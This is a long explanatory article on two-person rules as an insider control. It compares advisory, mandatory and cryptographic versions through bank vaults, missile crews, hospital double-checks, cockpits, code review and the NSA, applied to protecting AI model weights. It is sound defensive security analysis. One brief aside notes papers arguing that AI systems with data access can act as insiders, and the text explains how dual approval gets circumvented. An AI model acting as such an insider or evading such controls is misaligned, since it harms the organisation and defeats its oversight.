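# The two-person rule as an insider control: advisory, mandatory and cryptographic versions compared

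## What a two-person rule is and what it is meant to stop

A two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to take part in an action, so that nobody can carry it out alone. It is meant to limit the harm that a single trusted person can do. Banks apply such rules to their vaults, armed forces to nuclear weapons, and software companies to changes in their most sensitive systems. The rule is also called two-person control, two-party control or dual authorisation.

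Most security measures keep strangers out but do little about someone who already holds a badge and a password. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that such a person also understands the organisation's security arrangements and may have authority over colleagues. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company's systems between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal cloud account. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, for the benefit of China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

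Insiders leak and sabotage as well as steal. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes the cases of Chelsea Manning and Terry Childs. Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, sent classified reports and diplomatic cables to online outlets. Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, was the only person with the keys to the city's computer network in 2008, and he shut the whole city government out of it for weeks. He at first refused to give up the keys even from jail, according to *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a review for the US weapons laboratory Sandia.

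An insider, then, is a person with authorised access who harms the organisation, whether by choice, under coercion or by mistake. This is wider than ordinary usage. Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust, which fits Ding better than it fits a tired engineer who deletes the wrong directory. But the official US definitions that Pistillo and colleagues quote cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", and the wide sense suits two-person rules, because a second pair of eyes may catch a wrong command as well as a theft. (Both papers also argue that AI systems with access to an organisation's data can be insiders.)

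A two-person rule restricts a particular action, not everything else the same person might do. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed its models, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Even strict controls on access to a laboratory's models, such as a two-person rule, would not stop someone from plugging a recorder into the back of a television.

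### Three strengths of the rule, applied to one action

The action that matters most in an AI laboratory is probably copying model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A researcher may have a good reason to copy weights out of secure storage and onto another machine, such as an experiment on a new cluster, but a thief would type much the same command.

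Under an advisory rule, the laboratory expects her to ask a colleague to check the request first, but she can still act alone because the storage system accepts her credentials either way. If she skips the check, the laboratory may find out from its logs, but only after the copy has been made.

Mandatory dual approval builds the check into the storage system. Her command only opens a request, and the system does not release the file until a second authorised person, the approver, grants that request. She can no longer skip the check because she forgot to ask the colleague or decided he was too busy. The protection now depends on the software, and therefore on whoever can change its settings.

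The cryptographic version, m-of-n control, removes that dependence. The laboratory encrypts the stored weights and divides the decryption key into shares for n people, any m of whom can rebuild it. If m is 3 and n is 5, two people cannot rebuild the key together. Pedersen describes the scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed in 1979, in which a group even one share short learns nothing about the secret. An administrator cannot waive the requirement, because no setting on the machine can supply the missing share. Some systems use signatures from m people instead of shares.

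These three arrangements differ most plainly in their collusion floor, the smallest number of people who must knowingly take part for the forbidden action to succeed. For copying weights, the stated floor, meaning the number on paper, is one under an advisory rule, two under mandatory dual approval and m under cryptographic control. The effective floor is the number that remains after accounting for shortcuts, shared systems and inattention. An approver who grants every request without reading it takes part unknowingly, so a two-person rule that depends on him has an effective floor of one.

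Requiring a second person helps only if conspiracies are rarer than lone wrongdoers. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state computing guideline, contains the usual assumption that malicious collusion between two or more authorised people is "much less likely" than misconduct by one. This is plausible, but the guideline gives no number for it.

### From bullion safes to nuclear weapons

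Many people associate the two-person rule with the Cold War. Pedersen found it about a century earlier, in the transport of gold. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway carried bullion from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, each needing a different key, and it kept the keys off the train so that nobody could open a safe on the way. (Thieves with help from railway staff copied both keys, and robbers have defeated dual custody several times since.)

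Banks turned the practice into a standard, largely because they feared lawsuits. In 1878 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania found that a safe deposit company had failed to take ordinary care after somebody opened a customer's box with a key and emptied it. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised companies never to keep a key to a box once they had rented it out, and to open and close the vault only with two people present. The committee also complained about attendants "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight". The difference between the number of people required on paper and the number required in practice is therefore at least as old as the written rule, and in this case it arose because attendants were being polite. By 1914 the National Safe Deposit Company could tell the courts that its boxes opened only with two keys or combinations, one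 held by the customer and one by the company.

How the idea spread from banking to weapons is unclear. The next document Pedersen found is President Kennedy's June 1962 memorandum on permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes for these locks, and the first was protection against "an individual psychotic". Some of the locks used split knowledge, meaning that two men each set half of the code so that neither knew the whole.

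The military also created no-lone zones, areas that nobody may enter without a second authorised person, and made the requirement on that person stricter. Air Force instructions dating back to at least 1993 require each person in the zone to be able to quickly detect an incorrect or unlawful act by the other. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance of material by at least two people, each able to spot a wrong procedure. The main American catalogue of computer security controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, has a less demanding version, in which two authorised people must approve a command before it runs.

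If the rule requires only approval, the second person controls whether the researcher can start copying the weights. Continuous surveillance would also cover where she sends the copy next, but it would take much more of people's time. Under either definition, an approver who cannot tell a routine transfer from a suspicious one adds little protection.

### The Minuteman launch crew

The best-known two-person rule governs the launch of Minuteman nuclear missiles, and it is almost entirely physical. At Delta One, a launch control centre in South Dakota that the Air Force deactivated in 1993, two officers kept watch in a capsule 31 feet underground. A yellow line on the floor marked the start of the no-lone zone. The officers carried sidearms and were allowed to shoot to prevent sabotage or an unauthorised launch, according to the National Park Service's *History of Minuteman Missile Sites*.

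The launch keys were kept in a red steel box above the deputy commander's console, secured with the duty crew's own locks. At each crew change, those locks came off and the officers counted the keys, a retired missile officer recalls in Wilderman's *Behind Blast Doors*. The U.S. Air Force's *MAF life* describes a similar safe at a centre in Montana in 2015, which had two locks and required both officers to open it.

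On receiving a launch order, the two officers would check that it was authentic, open the box and take one key each to their separate consoles. They then had to turn the keys in unison. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The locks on the box stop one officer from getting at the keys, and the distance between the switches would stop an officer who had both keys from using them alone. Neither measure depends on anyone paying attention, which matters because Wilderman describes the officers sleeping in shifts.

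At least two people in the capsule would therefore have to collude to turn the keys, but they could not launch a missile by themselves. Each crew casts only one "launch vote" by turning its keys, and the missile needs votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article on the current Minuteman III. At least four people must therefore turn keys, and the crews also need codes. (A command aircraft offers another route to launch.) The designers worried about refusal too, so several launch centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. A rule that only required everyone's consent would have given each crew a veto.

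The two-person rule protects against crews who act without an order. It does not constrain the order itself, because only the president can authorise a launch, and he needs no second person to do so.

### Separation of duties and two-factor login

Separation of duties, which gives different steps of a process to different people, is one of two common controls that are easily confused with the two-person rule. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says that security staff who administer access controls must not also administer the audit functions. In the laboratory, this would mean that a researcher who can copy weights cannot erase the log of what she copied. That makes the copying harder to hide, but she can still do it alone, which a two-person rule would prevent.

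Dividing a task into steps can also create a two-person rule in effect. If one employee can only request a payment and another can only release it, neither can make a payment alone. Pedersen notes that banks and IT departments use "segregation of duties" or "separation of duties" for both arrangements. The useful test is whether one person can complete the harmful action using only the access her job gives her.

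Two-factor login requires one person to give two proofs of identity, typically a password and a code from a phone. It protects against an outsider who has stolen the password. It does not stop an insider, who has her own password and phone, so the collusion floor stays at one person. A supposed two-person rule also has a floor of one if the same person controls both the requester's and the approver's accounts.

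### What to measure

Versions of the rule can be compared on three quantities. The collusion floor measures the protection, while the delay to the action and the working time people spend on it measure the burden. The delay can be much longer than the working time. An approver may need two minutes to read a request for model weights, but if he is asleep in another time zone, the request waits for hours until morning.

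The Minuteman crews had the opposite balance. According to the National Park Service, the officers at Delta One would have finished their part of a launch in under five minutes. To make that possible, two of them stayed in the capsule around the clock, which comes to 48 officer-hours a day for a single launch centre. Not all of that time was due to the rule, since the officers also monitored the missiles. Still, an organisation that cannot tolerate delay has to pay people to be on duty before they are needed.

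Where neither is practical, an organisation usually provides an emergency override that lets one person act alone, normally with a log and a review afterwards. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public safety depends on an immediate response, and its catalogue includes an audited override for such situations. Anyone who can use the override needs no accomplice, so the collusion floor for them is one.

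## Advisory rules: a second person is expected but can be skipped

Under an advisory rule, anyone can act alone at any time, whereas an emergency override permits this only in an emergency. The rule may be a written policy or just a custom. The person who wants to act sends a colleague a request but can go ahead without waiting for an answer, even if the colleague later objects or never opens the request.

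Pedersen distinguishes engineered two-person control, which relies on hardware or software, from human two-person control, which works only if people follow the procedure. Advisory rules are the human kind. A researcher who wants to steal model weights can type the command without asking the colleague who is supposed to check her request, or type it after he refuses, so she doesn't have to bribe or deceive him. The collusion floor, meaning the minimum number of people needed for the theft, therefore stays at one even if the policy calls for three reviewers.

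### Before, during or after the act

Only a review before the act can prevent a mistake. If the researcher has accidentally typed the address of a publicly readable server, a colleague can point that out before the weights leave storage. But the researcher has to wait for the review, and people who are waiting are tempted to go ahead without it.

With notification at the time, the storage system messages the colleague when the copy starts, and the researcher carries on. To prevent the harm, the colleague has to read the message, recognise the problem and stop the transfer before it finishes. One terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second network link. He might manage that during a working day, but probably not at three in the morning.

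If the second person reviews actions afterwards, the researcher does not have to wait. The reviewer reads the log the next day or checks a sample of the week's actions. This suits actions that the organisation can undo. A reviewer who finds a harmful change in a program can restore the previous version, but cannot make copied weights secret again. Review may still stop a slow theft partway through. Linwei Ding removed files from Google over about eleven months, so a reviewer who checked such transfers every week would have had more than 40 chances to notice.

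All three versions have some value even though one person can defeat them. Most employees are honest and will usually ask a colleague, who will catch some errors. The requests and replies leave a record, and an employee who ignored a written rule will find it hard to claim later that she misunderstood it. Fear of having to explain themselves may also deter some employees from skipping the request.

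### Two nurses and one dose

The best measurements of how well such rules catch mistakes come from hospitals. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs, particularly high-risk ones such as insulin and opioids, before a patient receives them. Hospitals call these checks mandatory, but in most cases nothing enforces them, so a nurse can give an injection that no colleague has checked.

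Policies often call for an independent check, in which the second nurse works from the original order without hearing the first nurse's answer. In what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse says "this is five millilitres, isn't it?" and the second tends to see five millilitres.

Johanna Westbrook, who studies health systems at Macquarie University, led a large observational study of medication double-checking, published in 2021. Observers in an Australian children's hospital watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 children. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses checked independently in 1% of those cases and shared information during the check in 93% (Westbrook, 2026, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*). Westbrook and her colleagues found no association between double-checking and the number or severity of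 errors.

A second nurse was almost always present, as the rule required, but she almost never checked the dose independently. Observers saw only about 36 independent checks among the doses that required one, so the study provides limited evidence about them. The check was incomplete or missing for only 6.5% of the doses that required one, or roughly 230. With so few doses for comparison, the study could have missed a modest benefit from checking.

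For another 1,577 doses, the policy left a second check to the nurse's judgement, and the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors than the rest. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for these checks. Perhaps people benefit more from a check they request because they are unsure than from one the policy requires, though an observational study cannot establish that.

Westbrook's team later ran a simulation to find out whether real independence would help. Nurses worked sometimes alone and sometimes in independent pairs, giving medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. Experienced nurses caught significantly more errors in pairs than alone, but nurses with less than five years' experience did not. Each nurse was about 10% less likely to notice an error when working with a partner, which Westbrook attributes to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard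 at a shared task. Two slightly less careful nurses can still catch more errors between them than one careful nurse, as the experienced pairs did. The nurses overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

Earlier research is limited. In a systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies and rated only three as good. One, in a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to less than half the odds of an error. In another, a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of the double-checking group noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-checking group, but the difference was not statistically significant and the two groups handled different drugs. The third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

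The review also covers a much larger trial from 1992, with 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards. Nurses made 2.12 errors per thousand doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it, or about one fewer error in every 1,200 doses. Even this difference is uncertain, because error rates fell on all the wards during the trial and staff had to report some kinds of error themselves.

One pediatric intensive care unit dropped its requirement for independent double checks. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) examined what followed in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical errors, their data covered 37,968 high-risk doses over 40 months, and doses that were independently double-checked did not have a lower rate of problems than those checked once.

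Westbrook concludes that hospitals should end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a second opinion, partly because each check takes six to nine minutes. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, disagrees. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, a reply to Koyama and colleagues, it agreed that high-quality studies are lacking but defended selective use of the checks. Both positions would still have nurses double-check fewer doses. The evidence shows that even when a hospital requires careful, independent checks, nearly all of them can fall short of this standard, but it does not show that checks meeting the standard are useless.

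### Why people skip the check

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, in which nurses made the required checks for anywhere from about half of doses to nearly all of them. Often there was no second nurse to ask, or the ward was too busy. Some junior nurses hesitated to ask senior ones for fear of annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. Dutch nurses described assessing the risk themselves and skipping the check when it seemed low, and some had a colleague check afterwards.

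Adherence also varied between steps of the same procedure. In a British children's hospital, nurses followed most steps of the double-check more than 90% of the time, but they independently checked the dose calculation in only 30% of cases. A second person would probably have helped most at this step, which also took more effort than the others.

Training does not necessarily stop staff from skipping the second check. A neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia responded to poor adherence with lectures, posters, feedback and a new standard procedure. The share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation then fell from 79.3% to 4.7%. The researchers blamed the difficulty of finding a free colleague and nurses' reluctance to interrupt one who was busy. By contrast, a children's imaging service in the United States built the check into a pause that staff already took before each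 procedure, alongside reminders and weekly feedback, and adherence rose from zero to 90%. Staff caught four pump-programming errors this way, with little delay.

An AI laboratory that relies on an advisory rule would have the same practical problem, because a researcher who wants to move model weights at eleven at night has to find a colleague who is awake. The colleague should look up the destination himself and compare it with the plan for the experiment. If the researcher first tells him "it's just the copy for the new cluster", she primes him to see what she described.

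All of these studies concern honest mistakes. A nurse who meant to do harm could easily have avoided the second check, but none of the studies covers such a case.

### The second person in the cockpit

Aviation adopted a similar rule because of deliberate harm. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz locked himself alone in the cockpit of a Germanwings airliner and steered it into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board, according to prosecutors cited by Reuters (2015). Within hours of the prosecutors' account, several airlines said they would never leave a pilot alone in the cockpit. The head of Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, at first saw no need for the change, but the company reversed its position almost immediately. The United States already required two people in the cockpit.

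Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a one-page bulletin, *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015). It recommended that airlines reassess the risk of a pilot leaving the cockpit and keep at least two authorised people there at all times, or find an equivalent safeguard. EASA called the recommendation temporary and stated at the top of the page that recommendations were not mandatory.

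This made the rule advisory in two ways. An airline could decline to adopt it, and if the airline did adopt it, a crew could still break it. The crew could face discipline, but the aircraft would still fly with one person in the cockpit. The second person is usually a flight attendant, who cannot take over the controls but can open the door for the other pilot and raise the alarm. That would have mattered on the Germanwings flight, though the attendant might not be able to stop a pilot who was willing to attack or who acted very quickly.

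Early in 2016 EASA surveyed the industry about the measures and received more than 3,700 replies from people and organisations. Individual pilots sent 86% of them, so EASA counted only a sample of the pilots' replies, along with all those from airlines, national authorities and trade associations. Of the 268 respondents counted, 165 rejected the measures as not effective and appropriate and 81 supported them, according to EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016). Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned security. They also mentioned distraction, extra work and stress for cabin crew, and airlines that had never explained what the attendant was supposed to do in the cockpit. Many preferred better psychological screening and support for pilots.

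On 21 July 2016 EASA replaced the bulletin with one that left each airline to assess the risks and decide whether to keep two people in the cockpit. OPSGROUP (2016), which publishes information for flight operators, called the new guidance "kind of loose". Australia's regulator also told airlines to decide for themselves, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Some airlines in the European Union then kept two-person policies voluntarily, while others did not. At Lufthansa, a pilot was again alone in the cockpit during an incident in 2024. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), a bulletin EASA issued in May, lists that incident among four and again recommends two people in the cockpit at all times, reversing the agency's previous position. EASA now says that experience with such policies, both in countries that require them and at airlines that chose them, has not revealed new risks large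 enough to outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit.

The recommendation is still not mandatory. A national authority may accept an airline's refusal if the airline documents an equivalent level of safety, and the recommendation does not cover aircraft that have only pilots' seats in the cockpit. EASA's main stated concern has shifted to a pilot who falls ill while alone, though it considers both incapacitation and deliberate acts very unlikely. An advisory rule is better suited to illness than to murder, since a pilot who does not expect to collapse has no reason to keep the attendant out.

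Neither policy change was based on a count of crashes that the rule had prevented or caused, which are too rare to count. In 2016 EASA relied heavily on the opinions of an industry whose pilots would be under observation, and it warned that its survey might not be representative. The 2026 bulletin refers to operational experience and safety data but gives no figures.

### When the fear of being caught is enough

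Since an advisory rule cannot stop a determined insider, its protection against deliberate harm comes from deterrence. Suppose that an insider expects to gain *G* from a theft. She believes that the organisation will catch her with probability *p*, and that being caught will cost her *L* in lost pay, reputation and perhaps liberty. If she keeps the gain either way, her expected profit is *G* − *pL*. The rule deters her when

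*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose an insider would lose *L* = $2 million if caught selling the weights, and the probability *p* of being caught is one half. The expected penalty is $1 million, which is enough to discourage her from selling for $200,000 but not for $1.5 million. Better detection could raise the expected penalty to at most $2 million, so she would still profit from a higher offer even if she were certain to be caught.

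Her decision depends on her own estimate of *p*, which depends partly on what her colleagues do. If everyone else asks for a review every time, an unreviewed copy of the weights stands out. If researchers at a laboratory made 1,000 legitimate copies a year and skipped or cut short the review as often as the Australian nurses did their checks, 65 of those copies would look the same in the log as a theft. If they skipped it half the time, which is near the worst rate in the hospital studies, 500 would. Shortcuts by honest researchers therefore make the rule a weaker deterrent to theft, even though the shortcuts themselves do no damage.

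An insider is easier to deter when the organisation can undo the act and take back the gain. She then profits only if she isn't caught, so the condition for deterrence becomes *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*. With a 90% chance of detection and the same $2 million penalty, the rule would deter her from any theft worth less than $18 million. If she can keep the gain after being caught, the limit is $1.8 million. The lower limit applies to stolen weights, because a buyer who has a copy will not give it back.

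An advisory rule also protects the laboratory less well when the harm is irreversible. The largest penalty it can impose on one employee may be a tiny fraction of what the weights are worth, or of the damage someone could do with them. Punishing the employee afterward doesn't recover that value or undo the damage. If the rule deterred 99 would-be thieves out of 100, the remaining one could still steal all the weights.

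An insider who expects to leave has less to lose. If $1.5 million of the $2 million penalty is future pay from the laboratory, then once she has decided to resign, she will lose that pay whether or not she is caught, and only $500,000 of the penalty remains. At even odds of detection, an offer of $300,000 that she would have refused a month earlier is now worth taking. A weekly review may not reach her last day's work until after she has left. The laboratory then depends on the courts, which are slow (a jury convicted Ding nearly three years after he removed the last of the files) and may not be able to reach her if she has moved abroad.

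The risk of punishment does not deter every insider. A tired engineer who copies the wrong directory does not know they have done anything wrong. Someone whose family is being threatened by criminals may know the penalty and still consider it a smaller loss than harm to their family.

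## Mandatory dual approval: software refuses to act for one person

Mandatory dual approval does not depend on fear of punishment. It gives a colleague a chance to notice when a tired engineer names the wrong directory, and it prevents criminals who threaten one researcher's family from getting the weights through her alone. But it relies on several separate checks, and leaving out almost any of them can let one person act alone again.

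### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to copy model weights to a new cluster. In a well-built system, she starts with no permission to read them. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, suggests "no permanent access" for highly sensitive data, and Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes the same pattern for AI developers. If she still had a standing permission from an earlier project, she could copy the file without requesting approval, and the rule would be advisory in practice, however strictly the software treated people who filed requests.

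She names the file, the destination and the reason in her request. Software cannot easily check a reason typed as free text, so Google uses what its engineers call structured justification, a reference to a ticket or case. When a support worker opens a customer's payment details, for example, a program can confirm that the details belong to the customer in the cited case. A laboratory could check that the cited experiment exists and uses the model she requested. Without a reason, the approver can only decide based on whether he trusts her, which he probably does.

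The system also has to verify who is asking and who is approving, and a password is weak evidence of either. Anyone who can log in as two people can file a request and then approve it. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked classified files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. According to an agency memo described in MPR News' *NSA* (2014), a co-worker let him use a digital certificate, and Snowden captured the password that went with it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues out of them. A hardware key that the approver carries is harder to take unnoticed.

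Better authentication does not help if one person legitimately controls two accounts. *Threats & mitigations*, from the industry software security framework SLSA, describes someone who proposes a change from a secondary account and approves it from a primary one. The secondary account often belongs to an automated program that the person can influence. The system therefore has to count people rather than accounts, and its operators need to know which accounts each person controls.

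Next, the system sends the request to an eligible approver. At a minimum, it must exclude the researcher who made the request. It should also exclude people who know too little about the clusters to recognise a strange destination. If the researcher can choose among the remaining approvers, she may pick the one who asks the fewest questions, which is a reason to let the system choose at random.

The approval must apply only to the action that the approver saw. Suppose the approver accepts a request to copy a small test model. If the system records only that "a copy" was approved, the requester can substitute the file name of the laboratory's best model before running the command. To prevent this, the system can compute a cryptographic hash of the approved request, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes. Before running the command, the system computes the hash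 again and refuses to proceed if the hashes differ.

Once the second person approves, the researcher gets a permission that covers only this copy of the weights and expires after, say, an hour. Without an expiry, approvals would gradually recreate the standing access that the system was meant to remove. If 50 researchers each got one permanent approval, all 50 could then copy the weights without a second person.

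When her permission expires, the copy she made remains. NIST notes that an access policy applies only within the system that enforces it, so the new cluster needs its own controls.

Finally, the system logs who asked, who approved and what ran. Without a log, the laboratory could not investigate two people who colluded, or discover that one approver approves every request within seconds. The log is useless if either the requester or the approver can erase it. An older revision of NIST's catalogue, reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, includes a control requiring two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

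### What NIST requires

Control AC-3(2) in the NIST catalogue requires dual authorisation but leaves each organisation to specify which privileged commands or other actions need two people's approval. A laboratory could therefore comply by requiring two approvals to delete backups while still letting one person copy the weights, so a claim of compliance means little without the list of actions covered.

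NIST advises organisations to consider rotating dual-authorisation duties to reduce the risk of collusion. A researcher who deals with the same approver every week has time to learn whether he would collude with her, or at least whether he reads what he approves. Rotation limits that time, but NIST does not specify how often duties should rotate.

Under NIST's earlier wording, preserved in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, organisations "do not require" dual authorisation when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The current revision only advises them to consider the risk. For a laboratory, this concern about emergencies is a reason to vary the approval requirement by action. Copying weights to another cluster can nearly always wait for an approver, but shutting down a server that is leaking them should probably need only one person.

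AC-3(2) requires a second person to approve an action, but a system could instead require that person to repeat it. Pedersen describes an experimental system called ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), which Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built for computer administrators. Two administrators work separately on clones of the same machine, and the system applies a change only if both have made it. The researchers asked test users to install a back door, a hidden way into the machine, without telling them what kind. Every user chose a different type or location, so no two changes matched and ISE-T detected them all.

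ISE-T requires the second administrator to do the work himself, so he cannot approve it unread. But the test users had not coordinated, and two colluding administrators could agree on the same back door. The stated minimum number of people needed to defeat ISE-T is therefore two, the same as for ordinary approval, and ISE-T takes much more of the second person's time.

### Google's multi-party authorisation

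Google's published design, which its engineers call multi-party authorisation, starts by limiting what each action can do. An administrator traditionally opens an interactive session on a server and can then type almost any command, so an approver who lets her open the session has little idea what she will do. Recording the session may not help much either. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many session-recording tools. They recommend replacing such sessions with narrow functions that each do one thing, such as installing a particular configuration file, so that the approver knows quite precisely what he is authorising.

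Some approvals cover broad access, such as membership of a group that can enter production systems. Barrett and colleagues consider broad approvals useful for rare tasks that nobody has built a function for, but they prefer narrow ones where possible. If a task requires an interactive session, a laboratory can route the session through a closely monitored intermediary machine and require a colleague's approval for each command.

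The approver must also be able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having an independent person audit a share of all approvals. Both remedies come after the approval, which may be too late to protect model weights. A laboratory could avoid part of the problem by never sending a manager's request to that manager's subordinates for approval.

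Another weakness is that the requester and approver usually work on the same kind of company computer. An outsider who can break into one may be able to break into both, and could then file and approve a request without either person knowing. For very risky operations, the engineers recommend that the requester also confirm the action on a separate, hardened phone, which they call three-factor authorisation. This doesn't stop insiders on its own, because requesters confirm their own requests. Combined with a second person's approval, it protects against both insiders and outsiders.

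A related Google system controls which programs may run, because an engineer who cannot read users' data directly might write a program that reads it for her. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the system's checks on the code and configuration that staff deploy to Google's production machines. The checks are meant to stop any employee from doing this alone. An AI laboratory faces the same risk, because the programs that serve a model to customers must be able to read its weights.

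Google's services share an authorisation framework, so the company can easily require a second approval for an action by editing a policy file. A similar edit could remove the requirement, and Barrett and colleagues expect the policy to become one of the most security-sensitive pieces of configuration a company has.

### Two-person code review

Many programmers already work under mandatory dual approval. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and changing code, a programmer proposes a change in a "pull request". The project's administrators can protect the main branch, the official version of the code, so that GitHub will not merge a change until a set number of reviewers have approved it.

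The difficulty is ensuring that the reviewers approved the version that the site merges. A programmer might submit harmless code, obtain approval, and add something malicious just before the merge. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* calls this a "just-in-time attack". GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two optional settings against it. One cancels approvals whenever the proposed change is altered, and the other requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who last altered it. GitHub considers cancellation safer for projects that fear someone will add unapproved content to an approved request.

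Software that enforces dual approval can count approvals incorrectly. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes a flaw, corrected that year, that had allowed code into a protected branch without an approved pull request. The site combined genuine approvals from separate requests, even though no single request had enough.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) turns these practices into a standard. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels for how an organisation manages its code, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree to every change in a protected branch. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author is an outsider. The approval must cover the final version, and approval in one project does not carry over to another. The reviewers must be able to see clearly what the change would do.

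The last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. A reviewer who sees an image file as raw data cannot tell what the image shows. In another attack that SLSA describes, a programmer submits one change that adds malicious code and another that removes it. A reviewer who looks only at the combined result sees nothing wrong, but the malicious version remains in the project's history, where someone may later be able to run it.

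Exceptions create further gaps. If a company exempts documentation from review and defines it as any file whose name ends in ".md", an insider can submit a malicious program called "help.md" and later get someone to run it. The framework's advice on robots is not entirely consistent. The requirements let an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot from two-person review, but the threat analysis, a working draft published alongside the current version 1.2, recommends two human reviewers even for changes that robots write. The safety of the exemption depends on the robot, which counts as trusted only if nobody can influence its code alone.

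According to the threat analysis, SLSA does not address collusion between two trusted people, an author who tricks a reviewer with code that only looks harmless, or a reviewer who approves code without looking at it. More reviewers or more senior ones may help, but with diminishing returns.

### The NSA after Snowden

Snowden had been a systems administrator, someone who runs an organisation's computers and can often read what they store. In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had similar access in parts of the agency's network, and most of them were contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013). Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that the agency was considering a two-person rule and wanted to automate more of the administrators' work. Automation would reduce the number of people the rule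 had to cover.

Within days Alexander said in a television interview that the agency would introduce the rule. A press report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) described it as a second check on each attempt to reach sensitive information. By July, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) was describing a stricter version, in which two administrators had to work simultaneously to reach key information. This version is closer to continuous surveillance than to approval, and it makes it harder for one person to pose as two by using a borrowed certificate.

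Alexander said the rule was already in place but that some 15,000 sites remained to be fixed. He said the agency now locked the server rooms holding such data and required two people to enter them. In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the security expert Schneier (2013) called the measure effective but expensive. He also noted that the US Navy had introduced two-person control of encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union.

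The best public evidence on what happened next is a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*. The NSA had started 40 security initiatives after the leak, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34. The auditors examined seven initiatives that they considered especially important, visited four sites, and found that the agency had only partially implemented two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. At three of the sites they found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys.

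An unlocked rack is a risk even in a room that nobody may enter alone, because if the two administrators work in different aisles, either can reach any machine. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also found that the agency did not supervise people closely enough once they were inside.

Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many users had privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires, and it no longer had the spreadsheet behind the figure it first reported. It withdrew some users' access and made them reapply, but the total then rose steadily. It also had not fully deployed technology to monitor what these users did. The auditors blamed the lack of an overall strategy. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after the leak and made extensive progress. It also said it could not eliminate all insider risk, and the auditors agreed.

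None of this shows whether the rule stopped anyone. The audited initiative concerned entry to rooms, and an administrator can do most of her work from a desk elsewhere. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) called the public version of the audit heavily redacted, and most of the list of 40 initiatives is missing from it, so it is unclear how far the agency applied a similar rule to commands that administrators type remotely. The audit does show that, even in an agency with strong reasons to hurry, a rule announced within weeks was still incomplete three years later.

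### Who can change the rule

An insider does not have to take the route that the designers intended. If there are *k* routes to the weights, and route *i* needs *f*ᵢ people who knowingly take part, the collusion floor is the smallest of these numbers:

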